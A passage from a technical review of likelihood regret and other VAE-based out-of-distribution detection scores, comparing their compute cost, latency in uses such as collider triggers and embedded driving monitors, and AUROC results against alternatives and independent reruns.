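Both variants must also store the networks' intermediate results for the backward pass. These grow with the batch size too, and they take up most of the memory in the latent variant. The 786,432 outputs of a decoder with 256 levels per value would occupy about 3 MB per image, or 0.8 GB for a batch of 256.

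Even with enough storage, memory bandwidth limits the encoder variant's speed. At each step Adam reads four numbers per weight and writes back three, which moves about 41 MB per input, or 4.1 GB over 100 steps. A device with a bandwidth of 1 TB per second would need at least 4 ms per input for this traffic alone, so it could process at most about 240 inputs per second, however well the software arranges the batch. A batch of 256 would take more than a second to finish, so batching would raise throughput but could make each input wait longer.

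### Measured running times

Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret takes less than 0.3 s per image, about as long as their importance-weighted estimate, and they consider this acceptable. They do not name the hardware or make clear whether the figure includes the two likelihood estimates. If it covers only the refit and each estimate takes about as long, a complete score could take up to 0.9 s.

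The paper's reviewers disagreed on how much this matters. One described "very little computational overhead", on the scale of seconds, and thought the method practical. Another listed the increased computing time among the limitations the paper discusses. Both views are reasonable for different workloads, since none of the paper's experiments involves a stream of inputs. Xiao and colleagues' public code includes scripts for likelihood regret, the likelihood ratio and input complexity, so a user can time all three on the same machine.

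Floto and colleagues describe likelihood regret, likelihood ratios and a related gradient-based score as "significantly slower" than the VAE's own forward pass. They report that their tilted prior, which needs one pass through each network, processes up to four orders of magnitude more images per second.

A factor of 10,000 is far more than the 451 that the cost model gives for the encoder variant with 200 samples. If the largest speed-up is over likelihood regret, batching could account for much of the difference, because the tilted prior's score can be computed in large batches while the refits run one at a time. A decoder that takes more compute than the encoder would explain only a little of it, since the ratio would rise to no more than 600 even if D were far larger than E.

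Searching for a latent code can take even longer. An AnoGAN-style search takes several seconds per sample, which Lüer and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. They replaced the search with an encoder, which takes less than 2 ms. Their inputs were heartbeat recordings of only 160 values each, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the delay seems more likely to come from the search's many sequential steps than from the size of the input.

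These times all come from different hardware, so they show only the rough scale of the differences. A fair comparison would also need a fixed batch size, chosen to suit the application. A monitor that must react immediately should process one input at a time, whereas an archive can be processed in the largest batches that fit in memory.

### From one image to a million

The next table converts some of these times into total workloads, assuming that each device processes one input at a time and that "several seconds" means three.

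| Method | Time per input | A million inputs on one device | Devices needed for 10,000 inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder in place of a latent search | 2 ms | 33 minutes | 20 |
| Likelihood regret, if 0.3 s covers everything | 0.3 s | 83 hours | 3,000 |
| Likelihood regret, if the two estimates are extra | 0.9 s | 250 hours | 9,000 |
| AnoGAN-style search | 3 s | 833 hours | 30,000 |

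For an archive, 83 device-hours is acceptable. Ten devices would finish in a little over eight hours, and no image needs an immediate result. A forward pass 10,000 times faster would process the same million images in 30 seconds on one device, but that difference may not matter to someone who screens an archive once.

For a permanent stream, however, the 3,000 devices have to run all the time. Better batching could reduce that number to 12 if a device could refit 256 inputs in the time it takes to refit one. The latent variant might come close to this when the decoder is small, but the encoder variant would still need at least 42 devices because of the memory traffic described above. The figures of 12 and 42 are lower limits, and a real system would need spare capacity for bursts.

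Latency also sets a limit, which adding devices cannot remove. Suppose a camera on a production line takes ten pictures per second and a rejecting arm stands 0.2 s further down the line. If each refit takes 0.3 s, three devices taking turns could keep up with the camera, but every score would arrive after the part had passed the arm. The factory would have to move the arm, slow the line or use a faster score, perhaps refitting only the pictures that a faster check has flagged.

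### Particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider has some of the tightest limits on time per input. Its proton beams cross 40 million times per second, and the experiments cannot store all the data. A system called a trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep, which reduces the data rate by three orders of magnitude. Its first stage applies its filters in less than a microsecond and runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task.

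Physicists would like the trigger to keep unusual collisions even when no theory predicts them, which is a form of OOD detection. *Fast Particle-based Anomaly Detection Algorithm with Variational Autoencoder*, by Liu, Gandrakota and colleagues, presents a VAE designed with future triggers in mind. The VAE takes jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, as input and is trained on the common jets that light quarks and gluons produce. The first version reconstructs each jet. The second, CLIP-VAE, drops the decoder after training and scores each jet by the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prior.

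The KL term was a poor score in the first version because the reconstruction loss underestimated the error on badly reconstructed jets, so training pulled their encodings too strongly towards the prior. CLIP-VAE corrects this by leaving out the KL term during training for a fraction of the jets with the highest reconstruction loss.

Removing the decoder from Liu and colleagues' smaller architecture reduced the work per jet from 13.8 million to 6.95 million operations. They describe this as a twofold gain in latency, although their table lists operation counts rather than times on an FPGA. The chip also no longer has to keep the input in memory to compare it with a reconstruction.

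The smaller architecture lost some accuracy after the change, although the paper describes the two versions as similarly accurate. With the threshold set to let through one ordinary jet in 100, it caught a smaller share of eight of the nine types of unusual jet tested. The share fell from 77% to 53% for one kind of top-quark decay and from 57% to 35% for one kind of Higgs decay. The larger architecture, a transformer, did better on four types after the change and worse on five.

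These operation counts provide real values for the cost model. The encoder takes 6.95 million operations, which leaves about 6.85 million for the decoder:

| Score for one jet | Operations |
|---|---|
| CLIP-VAE, encoder only | 6.95 million |
| Encoder and decoder | 13.8 million |
| Refit of the encoder, 100 steps | 3.5 billion |
| Refit of the latent distribution, 300 steps | 4.1 billion |

Refitting the encoder would take about 500 times as many operations as CLIP-VAE, when halving the number of operations was already enough to justify a new training method. The time limit would be even harder to meet. Finishing 100 steps in a microsecond would allow at most 10 nanoseconds per step. At 0.3 s per score, another 12 million beam crossings would occur before the first score was ready.

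Refitting would also take a lot of computing after the trigger. A thousandth of 40 million collisions per second is 40,000 per second, which would occupy 12,000 devices at 0.3 s each. Refitting is more plausible for recorded or simulated data. The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge, for example, asked researchers to score simulated collisions individually. Its largest channel has 8.5 million background events, with 10% reserved for testing. At 0.3 s per event, likelihood regret would take about 71 device-hours to score those 850,000 test events.

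Dropping the decoder may not reduce accuracy in this field. In *Deep set autoencoders for anomaly detection in particle physics*, Ostdiek (2022) trained VAEs for the challenge with different weights on the reconstruction loss and the KL term. He was surprised to find that detection was best with the reconstruction weight set to zero, which makes the decoder unnecessary. The resulting models were among the best in the challenge.

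Ostdiek found no clear explanation for this. His decoder reconstructed events badly, often with too many particles, so a better decoder might have changed the result. He also compared total losses rather than the gain from a refit, so the experiment does not test likelihood regret. It still weakens the case for running hundreds of decoder passes. Also, a model trained without a reconstruction loss has no usable decoder to refit against.

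### Driving monitors on small computers

Cars and robots receive fewer inputs per second than a collider but have much weaker computers. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, built a monitor that warns when the motion around a vehicle is unlike its training data. It computes optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Two encoders then process the horizontal and vertical motion, and the score comes from their KL divergences. As in CLIP-VAE, the decoder is needed only for training.

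*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) gives the same reason for the popularity of scores based on the latent distribution, and adds that they tend to detect out-of-distribution inputs better. These scores need only the encoder at test time.

On a workstation with a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor, the full monitor took 7.6 ms per detection, about half of it for optical flow. An earlier detector, which runs a decoder to compute reconstruction error, took 12.7 ms. Either would be fast enough for video. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, the full monitor took about half a second.

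Feng and colleagues therefore reduced the monitor's input from six optical-flow images to one and converted its weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit model runs on an Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They treated two earlier detectors in the same way. The times below are for one detection, including the preparation of the image:

| Detector | Runs a decoder | 32-bit, Raspberry Pi | 8-bit, with Edge TPU |
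|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced motion monitor | No | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms |
| Earlier latent-space detector | No | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms |
| Reconstruction-error detector (modified) | Yes | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms |

The motion monitor takes 58.3 ms per frame, so it can process 17 frames per second. The networks became more than four times faster, but the optical flow still takes 31.7 ms, so the total time fell by a factor of only 2.6. The detector with a decoder became slower because most of its decoder layers could not run on the accelerator, and sending intermediate results back over USB took more time than the accelerator saved.

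Converting the weights to 8 bits lowered accuracy a little, and shortening the input lowered it much more. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of shortening the input with F1, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When the input was cut from six optical-flow images to one, F1 fell from 0.976 to 0.574 on simulated rain from a dataset the monitor had not trained on, and from 0.831 to 0.698 on rain added to footage from the dataset it had trained on.

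Feng and colleagues doubt that single-pass scores would be efficient enough for such systems if they need several models or more than a dozen latent samples. Refitting is much slower. If E + D is the reconstruction-error detector's network time, 100 steps of the encoder variant take 200 to 300 times as long, or about 2.5 to 3.8 s per frame on the workstation and 67 to 101 s on the Raspberry Pi at 32 bits, not counting the likelihood estimates. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 m in the 58.3 ms that the motion monitor takes and at least 35 m during the workstation's refit.

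A refit also could not easily benefit from the 8-bit accelerator, which runs trained networks but does not train them. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so if a layer's weights range from −0.1 to 0.1, neighbouring values are about 0.0008 apart. An Adam step at the learning rate that Xiao and colleagues used changes a weight by about 0.0001, so rounding would cancel it. The device would have to keep a more precise copy of the weights and update it outside the accelerator, which would again require slow transfers over USB.

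## Is refitting more accurate than a forward pass?

The experiment that introduced likelihood regret compared it with its main alternatives on the same VAE, and likelihood regret had the best average accuracy. But almost all of its lead over the input-complexity correction came from one set of test images, and the correction was better at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. When researchers could also choose the model, most of the best published results did not use refitting.

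### All scores on the same VAE

Xiao and colleagues trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and scored 5,000 in-distribution images and 5,000 outliers for each pair of datasets. Besides likelihood regret, they tested the plain likelihood, the likelihood ratio, the complexity correction with two compressors, and a score that adds an input's reconstruction error to its encoding's distance from the training data ("latent distance" below). The table gives each score's AUROC.

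| Training data | Outliers | Encoder variant | Complexity, PNG | Complexity, JPEG2000 | Likelihood ratio | Latent distance | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.553 | 0.924 | 0.877 | 0.201 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.731 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1 | 0.453 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
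| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.981 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.792 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.807 | 0.183 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.315 | 0.632 | 0.527 | 0.494 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.447 | 0.576 | 0.465 |
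| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.983 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.974 | 1 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.431 | 0.258 |

With the Fashion-MNIST model, the encoder variant has an average AUROC of 0.997 over seven outlier sets. Latent distance, which needs only a forward pass, averages 0.972, so refitting has little room to improve on it. The table leaves out CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which every score except the likelihood ratio detected with an AUROC above 0.9.

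The differences are larger for the CIFAR-10 model. On SVHN, both compressors were more accurate than both variants of likelihood regret, and the latent variant reached only 0.843. The encoder variant was the most accurate on LSUN (scenes) and CelebA (faces), but no score did well on either.

The gap on SVHN looks wider when measured by FPR80. To catch 80% of house numbers, the encoder variant wrongly flags 18% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the PNG correction flags 5%. Together with its AUROC of 0.912, this low FPR80 implies that the PNG correction detects most house numbers easily but does badly on the hardest fifth, which outscore a random photograph only about 56% to 78% of the time.

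With 5,000 in-distribution and 5,000 out-of-distribution images, an AUROC of 0.875 has a standard error of only about 0.004 from the random choice of images. The gap of 0.037 between PNG and the encoder variant on SVHN is therefore probably real for this VAE. Retraining the VAE could still reverse their order, because the encoder variant's AUROC on SVHN varied between 0.835 and 0.875 when only β changed.

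The comparison was reasonably but not perfectly fair to the rival scores. Xiao and colleagues tried three noise levels for the likelihood ratio's background model and kept the best. But they left out the FLIF compressor, which had been much more accurate than PNG in Serrà and colleagues' tests on Glow.

A third VAE, trained on SVHN, gave a different ranking. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the plain likelihood scored 0.982, latent distance 0.955 and the likelihood ratio 0.936, all above the encoder variant's 0.924. PNG fell to 0.524. This VAE generally gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, so refitting has no inversion to correct. On single-colour images, the same VAE's likelihood scored only 0.213, while likelihood regret scored 1.

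### Most of the lead comes from noise

Averaging the CIFAR-10 results over the seven outlier sets, with and without the noise images, shows how much depends on that one set:

| Score | Average of all seven | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret, encoder variant | 0.891 | 0.874 |
| Likelihood regret, latent variant | 0.851 | 0.839 |
| Complexity, PNG | 0.742 | 0.861 |
| Complexity, JPEG2000 | 0.688 | 0.794 |
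| Likelihood ratio | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| Latent distance | 0.429 | 0.337 |
| Likelihood | 0.356 | 0.249 |

Removing the noise images cuts the encoder variant's lead over PNG from 0.149 to 0.013. Without those images, the latent variant falls behind PNG, even though it runs 300 optimisation steps per image and PNG needs none.

Refitting is also least necessary for noise, because the plain likelihood separates it from CIFAR-10 perfectly. The complexity correction starts from that same likelihood, so a detector could use both with almost no extra computation. It would flag any image whose complexity score is high or whose likelihood is lower than that of nearly every training image. Taking the better of the two scores on each outlier set gives an average of 0.880, only 0.011 below the encoder variant. A real combination might do slightly worse, because both thresholds would produce false alarms.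 Xiao and colleagues do not report testing such a combination.

A plain average also gives uniform noise the same weight as faces or house numbers. That may suit an engineer whose camera can fail and produce static, but the column that excludes noise is more useful to someone worried about unfamiliar objects in clean photographs.

### How much is it worth never to fail badly?

Xiao and colleagues emphasize likelihood regret's consistency more than its peak accuracy. They argue that it performs well "without any failure case", whereas every competing score fails in some cases. Their results support this: across 19 pairs of datasets, including the five with the VAE trained on SVHN, the encoder variant's lowest AUROC is 0.691, while every competing score has at least one AUROC below 0.14.

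This matters because the user of a detector seldom knows which outliers will arrive. A score with an AUROC near zero ranks outliers as more normal than normal data, so relying on it would be worse than guessing at random. Reversing the score would make it fail on the outliers it now detects well. This is a good argument for choosing likelihood regret over any one of these other scores on a VAE.

The case for likelihood regret is weaker against two rivals used together, since the likelihood does well where the complexity correction fails worst. Whether failures appear also depends on which outliers the experimenters tried. A reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' paper objected to its claim that an AUROC of about 0.87 on SVHN was close to 1, because a score at that level still ranks many pairs of inliers and outliers in the wrong order. The same reviewer had asked for the test on CIFAR-100.

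The AUROC of 0.582 in that test means the score puts 42% of pairs in the wrong order. The reviewer called the result "a bit disappointing" because classifier-based detectors reach around 0.90, but accepted it as an improvement on other likelihood-based scores. The failure is less severe than PNG's catastrophic failure on noise. However, a score this close to chance is of little use for detecting new classes of object, and refitting takes just as long as it does when the score works well.

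SVHN and CIFAR-100 test different abilities. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in subject, colour, contrast and texture, and a score could detect them by any of these differences. CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images mostly in subject. Good results on digits and house numbers are therefore weak evidence that a score can detect a new kind of animal.

### Each score on its preferred model

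Another reviewer mainly objected that the comparison was unfair, because Xiao and colleagues had tested the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction only on VAEs, while both scores had shown their best results on Glow and PixelCNN. The paper doesn't show which combination of model and score works best for a researcher who can choose any generative model. Two other reviewers asked why anyone should use a VAE for this task.

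The published results for each score on other models allow a rough answer:

| Score | Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret, encoder variant | VAE | 0.875 | 0.988 |
| Likelihood regret, last block refitted | Glow | 0.894 | at least 0.964 |
| Likelihood regret, last layer refitted | PixelCNN | 0.889 | at least 0.964 |
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | 0.931 | 0.994 |
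| Complexity, FLIF | Glow | 0.950 | 0.997 |
| Complexity, JPEG2000 | Glow | 0.974 | 0.493 |
| Complexity, PNG | Glow | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| Hierarchical VAE ratio | Hierarchical VAEs | 0.891 | 0.984 |

The likelihood ratio improves most with the change of model, from 0.265 on the VAE to 0.931 on PixelCNN++. The complexity correction with FLIF also does better than likelihood regret on both pairs. On CelebA it reaches 0.863, while likelihood regret reaches at most 0.774 on any of its three models. On these tests, refitting gives no accuracy advantage to a researcher who can choose the model.

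The reviewer's objection does not apply to PNG for this pair. PNG reached 0.912 on the VAE and only 0.787 on Glow, so testing it on a VAE did not put it at a disadvantage.

The results in the table come from different networks and test procedures, some more lenient than others, so small differences between them are unreliable. For example, Xiao and colleagues used held-out images as the in-distribution examples, while Serrà and colleagues used training images.

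Xiao and colleagues answered part of the objection by testing the complexity correction on Glow with the usual training and outlier datasets swapped. The correction scored near chance (0.518) with SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and only 0.633 with MNIST as the training data and Fashion-MNIST as the outliers. Its good results on Glow therefore depend on the outliers being simpler than the training data. Xiao and colleagues report no likelihood regret results for the same models, so these tests do not show that likelihood regret would do better.

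A score for VAEs is also useful in practice because someone may already have a VAE for another purpose, and likelihood regret works with it as it is. Generative models also need no labels, unlike classifiers. The reviewer who had mentioned classifiers found this convincing and raised the paper's rating from 6 to 7. The complexity correction shares both advantages, since it needs only the existing VAE and an image compressor.

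### Independent reruns and copied figures

Later papers often list likelihood regret among their baselines, but those results are new evidence only if someone reran the method. Floto and colleagues reran it when they introduced their tilted prior, training their own VAEs with five convolutional layers in the encoder. The next table compares their results for CIFAR-10 with the original ones.

| Outliers | Regret, original | Regret, rerun | PNG, original | PNG, rerun | Ratio, original | Ratio, rerun | Tilted prior |
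|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.792 | 0.032 | 0.797 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.807 | 0.335 | 0.688 |
| SVHN | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.265 | 0.732 | 0.143 |
| LSUN | 0.691 | 0.606 | 0.624 | 0.348 | 0.632 | 0.508 | 0.933 |
| CelebA | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.310 | 0.447 | 0.404 | 0.877 |
| Noise | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.851 | 1 |
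| Constant | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.902 | 0 |
| Average | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.657 | 0.630 | 0.538 | 0.634 |

Likelihood regret is the most reproducible of the three scores. None of its results changed by more than 0.085, whereas PNG's result fell by 0.331 on CelebA and the likelihood ratio's fell by 0.760 on MNIST. PNG again did better than refitting on SVHN and again failed on noise.

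With noise excluded, refitting does better relative to PNG in the rerun than in the original. Likelihood regret averages 0.865 and PNG 0.760, because PNG did much worse on scenes and faces. The near-tie in the original data may therefore partly depend on the particular VAE.

Which method looks best depends on whether you count wins or compare worst results. Floto and colleagues report that their tilted prior had the best result in 6 of 13 tests and the complexity correction in 4. But the tilted prior scored 0 on single-colour images and 0.143 on SVHN, which they attribute to the outliers being much simpler than the training data. Likelihood regret seldom came first, but its lowest score was 0.606. On LSUN, even the plain likelihood (0.833) scored higher than likelihood regret.

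Some details of the rerun call for caution. The paper describes the refit as gradient descent on "all model parameters", which would include the decoder. In the original experiments, refitting the decoder along with the encoder lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 0.195, so the rerun's 0.912 suggests that only the encoder changed. The JPEG2000 results are almost the same as those of the plain likelihood (0.215 and 0.209 on SVHN, 0.833 for both on LSUN), so the compressed size seems to have hardly affected the score. Two of the seven figures for likelihood regret match the original to three decimals, which may be a coincidence.

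*Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) appears to have copied its likelihood regret figures from the original paper, so they don't count as a second confirmation. It lists 0.88 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.92 for the reverse, and 0.99 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. These match the original results rounded to two decimals, and the paper's table has no likelihood regret figure for any other pair.

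Their own likelihood path method is a more serious challenge to refitting. It uses the VAE architecture that Xiao and colleagues released, but needs only a forward pass to check for an unusual combination of reconstruction error and encoding. One version reached 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 on the three pairs above.

Huang and colleagues argue that the likelihood hides this information because its parts can cancel. An outlier's unusually good reconstruction might raise the likelihood while its unusual encoding lowers it. The sum can then look ordinary, whereas keeping the parts separate shows that both are unusual.

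The VAEs being compared differ somewhat, because Huang and colleagues changed the training objective so that the encodings of ordinary images would have similar lengths, which makes unusual lengths easier to notice. They report results between 0.98 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for three versions of the method. Their comparison includes no noise, single-colour, face or scene images, so we can't tell from it whether the method avoids bad failures. But the SVHN results weaken the claim that a small VAE needs refitting to detect house numbers.

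On CIFAR-100 the same method reached only 0.62. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DoSE, which also combines several statistics, reached 0.57, and a method based on a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise in small steps, reached 0.61. These scores are not far from likelihood regret's 0.582. Methods that model pixels without labels seem to share this difficulty in general, and neither refitting nor a larger generative model removes it.

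Mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs were harder still, with every method scoring between 0.50 and 0.53. It is debatable whether a detector should flag these, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog and most users would want a classifier to accept it.

### Likelihoods of features instead of pixels

Much of the recent progress has come from computing likelihoods from image features. The features come from an encoder, usually a large network that someone else has already trained. (This encoder is not part of a VAE and has no matching decoder.)

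*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with two diffusion models. The model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, while the model trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly gives the house numbers a lower likelihood.

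In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on features from a ResNet-18 that had been trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, the likelihood of the features reached an AUROC of 0.865, and the likelihood of the noise vector that the diffusion model maps them to reached 0.885. Both are far above likelihood regret's 0.582. On SVHN, the two scores reached 0.933 and 0.939.

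Much of the accuracy comes from the features. A simpler score, the distance to the nearest training images in the same feature space, reached 0.897 on CIFAR-100 and 0.927 on SVHN. These methods also benefit from the class labels used to train the classifier, while a VAE is trained without labels. The comparison with likelihood regret therefore shows the value of labels and features more than any weakness in refitting.

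Ding and colleagues tested their method at a larger scale, using ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) as the in-distribution data. The table gives the average AUROC over four outlier sets for several encoders. "Nearest neighbours" is the distance score just described.

| Encoder | Trained with labels | Likelihood of features | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
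| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With the ViT encoder, the likelihood beats every other score that needs no in-distribution labels at test time. Adding the classifier's predicted class raises its result to 0.964, about level with the best established method (0.962). But the advantage largely disappears with other encoders. The same score ranges from 0.638 to 0.952 across encoders, a much larger difference than the gap between the two scores for any one encoder.

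The method can also fail on data that its diffusion model has not learned well. When Järve and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as training data, the likelihood of the features reached only 0.522 on similar outliers, close to chance. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709, and nearest neighbours reached 0.816. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned.

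Methods that don't need labels are still useful, for example in medical imaging. Ding and colleagues trained on microscope images of tissue without tumours and treated tumour images as outliers. The likelihood reached 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. In a field without a suitable encoder, we can't assume that feature likelihoods will detect outliers well, and a generative model trained directly on the images may be the only option.

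### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores won't fix the underlying problem. Most of their paper concerns classifiers. A network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning what separates either from a dog, so a dog may produce ordinary features and a confident prediction.

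One example is a ResNet-18 trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A detector based on distances between its features identified dogs as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network placed dogs among the cats. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, detectors based on the confidence of ImageNet classifiers also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average. The reviewer's figure of about 0.90 on CIFAR-100 therefore does not show that classifiers have solved the problem.

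Their criticism of generative models starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that x is an outlier rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the in-distribution data. A likelihood score uses only the denominator. Knowing p(x) perfectly does not determine the ratio, because the numerator depends on what the outliers are like.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable. In-distribution values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the in-distribution data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model whose mean lies far to the left of all the data fits the data very badly, but it ranks larger values as more unusual, which is the right order for these outliers. Its AUROC is 0.921, the best that any score can achieve here.

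Järve and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from the same ratio. If outliers are spread evenly over the space, p(x | OOD) is constant, and flagging low-density points gives the best possible AUROC. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often outliers are spread this evenly. Whether they are also depends on the coordinates. Stretching one region of the space to ten times its volume divides both densities there by ten. The ratio stays the same, but p(x) falls, so a detector that uses p(x) alone rates points in that region as more unusual. This helps explain why a likelihood can fail to detect outliers when it is computed on pixels but succeed when it is computed on features.

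Researchers still disagree about whether a better density model makes a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to ImageNet features and found that detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. However, when Ding and colleagues varied the training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features, better likelihoods went with better detection. Both results can be correct because the experiments used different features and changed the models in different ways, but neither result supports a general rule.

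The complexity correction fits this account well, with the compressor's implied distribution standing in for p(x | OOD). The correction works when the outliers are images that compress well, but it is less reliable on noise, to which the implied distribution assigns extremely low probability. The likelihood ratio's background model is a similar guess at p(x | OOD).

Likelihood regret uses no explicit assumption about outliers, but it identifies them only if they are the inputs that the encoder handles badly. This was true for handwritten digits and mostly true for house numbers. It was largely untrue for CIFAR-100, just as the small classifier's features failed to separate dogs from cats.

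### False alarms per million inputs

At an AUROC of 0.875, the error rates are hard to tolerate when a detector screens large numbers of images. The next table converts the FPR80 figures that Xiao and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 model into false alarms per million in-distribution images, with the threshold set to catch 80% of the outliers in each row.

| Outliers to be caught | Encoder variant | Complexity, PNG | Likelihood |
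|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 180,000 | 50,000 | 970,000 |
| LSUN | 460,000 | 500,000 | 770,000 |
| CelebA | 370,000 | 550,000 | 680,000 |
| Noise | 20,000 | 990,000 | 0 |
| Constant | 30,000 | 0 | 980,000 |

The zeros are rounded to two decimals, so they could stand for as many as 5,000 false alarms. A real detector would also need a single threshold for all kinds of outlier, but each row of the table has its own threshold.

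If one image in 1,000 were a house number, only one in 226 of the encoder variant's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 63 for PNG. Neither would be practical if a person had to check every flagged image.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses most outliers. Suppose the scores of photographs and house numbers follow bell curves of equal width, which roughly matches the encoder variant's AUROC and FPR80. A threshold that allows 1,000 false alarms per million would then catch only about 7% to 9% of the house numbers. The real share could be higher or lower, because it depends on the extreme scores, which neither measure describes well.

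Floto and colleagues timed the scores on a single graphics card, using Fashion-MNIST images. Likelihood regret processed 2.51 images per second and the PNG correction 102, so a million images would take about 111 hours and 2.7 hours respectively. If the speeds were similar for CIFAR-10, likelihood regret would take 40 times as long as the PNG correction to detect house numbers, and it raises more than three times as many false alarms. For detecting faces, likelihood regret would take an extra 108 hours per million images and raise 180,000 fewer false alarms, but it would still raise 370,000.

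## Can the cost of refitting be reduced?

Likelihood regret is slow because it takes 100 or more gradient steps for every input. A user can take fewer steps, estimate the result from a single gradient, do most of the work before deployment, or refit only for inputs that a faster score doesn't clearly classify. All of these save a lot of computation, but some also change what the score measures.

### Taking fewer steps

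Let E be the compute for one encoder pass and D the compute for one decoder pass. With S steps and K latent samples, the encoder variant takes (3S + 2)E + (2S + 2K)D. The table counts every pass as one unit.

| Steps | Units if K = 200 | Units if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 902 | 504 |
| 10 | 452 | 54 |
| 1 | 407 | 9 |

At K = 200, cutting the refitting steps from 100 to 10 only halves the arithmetic, because the two likelihood estimates still take 400 decoder passes. Running time falls by more than half, because only the refitting steps have to run in sequence.

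With K = 1, the two estimates are plain ELBOs, which are noisy. In the earlier worked example, the encoder's mean is off by 1.5, the posterior variance is 1/3 and the regret is 3.375 nats. Estimating that regret from a single latent sample would give a standard deviation of 2.6 nats. Averaging ten single-sample ELBOs lowers the standard deviation to 0.8 nats without shrinking the expected regret, as a larger K in the importance-weighted bound would. A ten-step refit with this averaging takes 72 units.

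Xiao and colleagues report accuracy at 100 steps for the encoder variant and 300 for the latent variant, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls with fewer steps. If the run is cut to one step, the score becomes a measure of gradient size. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the gain is roughly the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradients.

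The same may be nearly true of the latent variant, whose 300 steps can move each latent mean by only about 0.03. In the worked example the gradient is 4.5, so the estimate is 0.03 × 4.5 = 0.135 nats, and the refit gives 0.134. The two would agree less closely in a real VAE, where sampling noise makes the gradients change sign from step to step. Still, a single gradient might recover much of what those 300 steps measure, and this would take little compute to test.

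Larger steps would let refitting finish in fewer steps, but they risk making it unstable. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues tried to refit whole generative models to single inputs with a few optimisation steps in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022). The updates were so unstable that the team abandoned the scores that relied on them.

Stopping the refit as soon as the gain passes the alarm threshold saves little computation when outliers are rare, because refitting still runs to the end on ordinary inputs. Stopping early on ordinary inputs too, for example when the gain levels off, would save more, but it would miss any outlier whose ELBO rises slowly at first.

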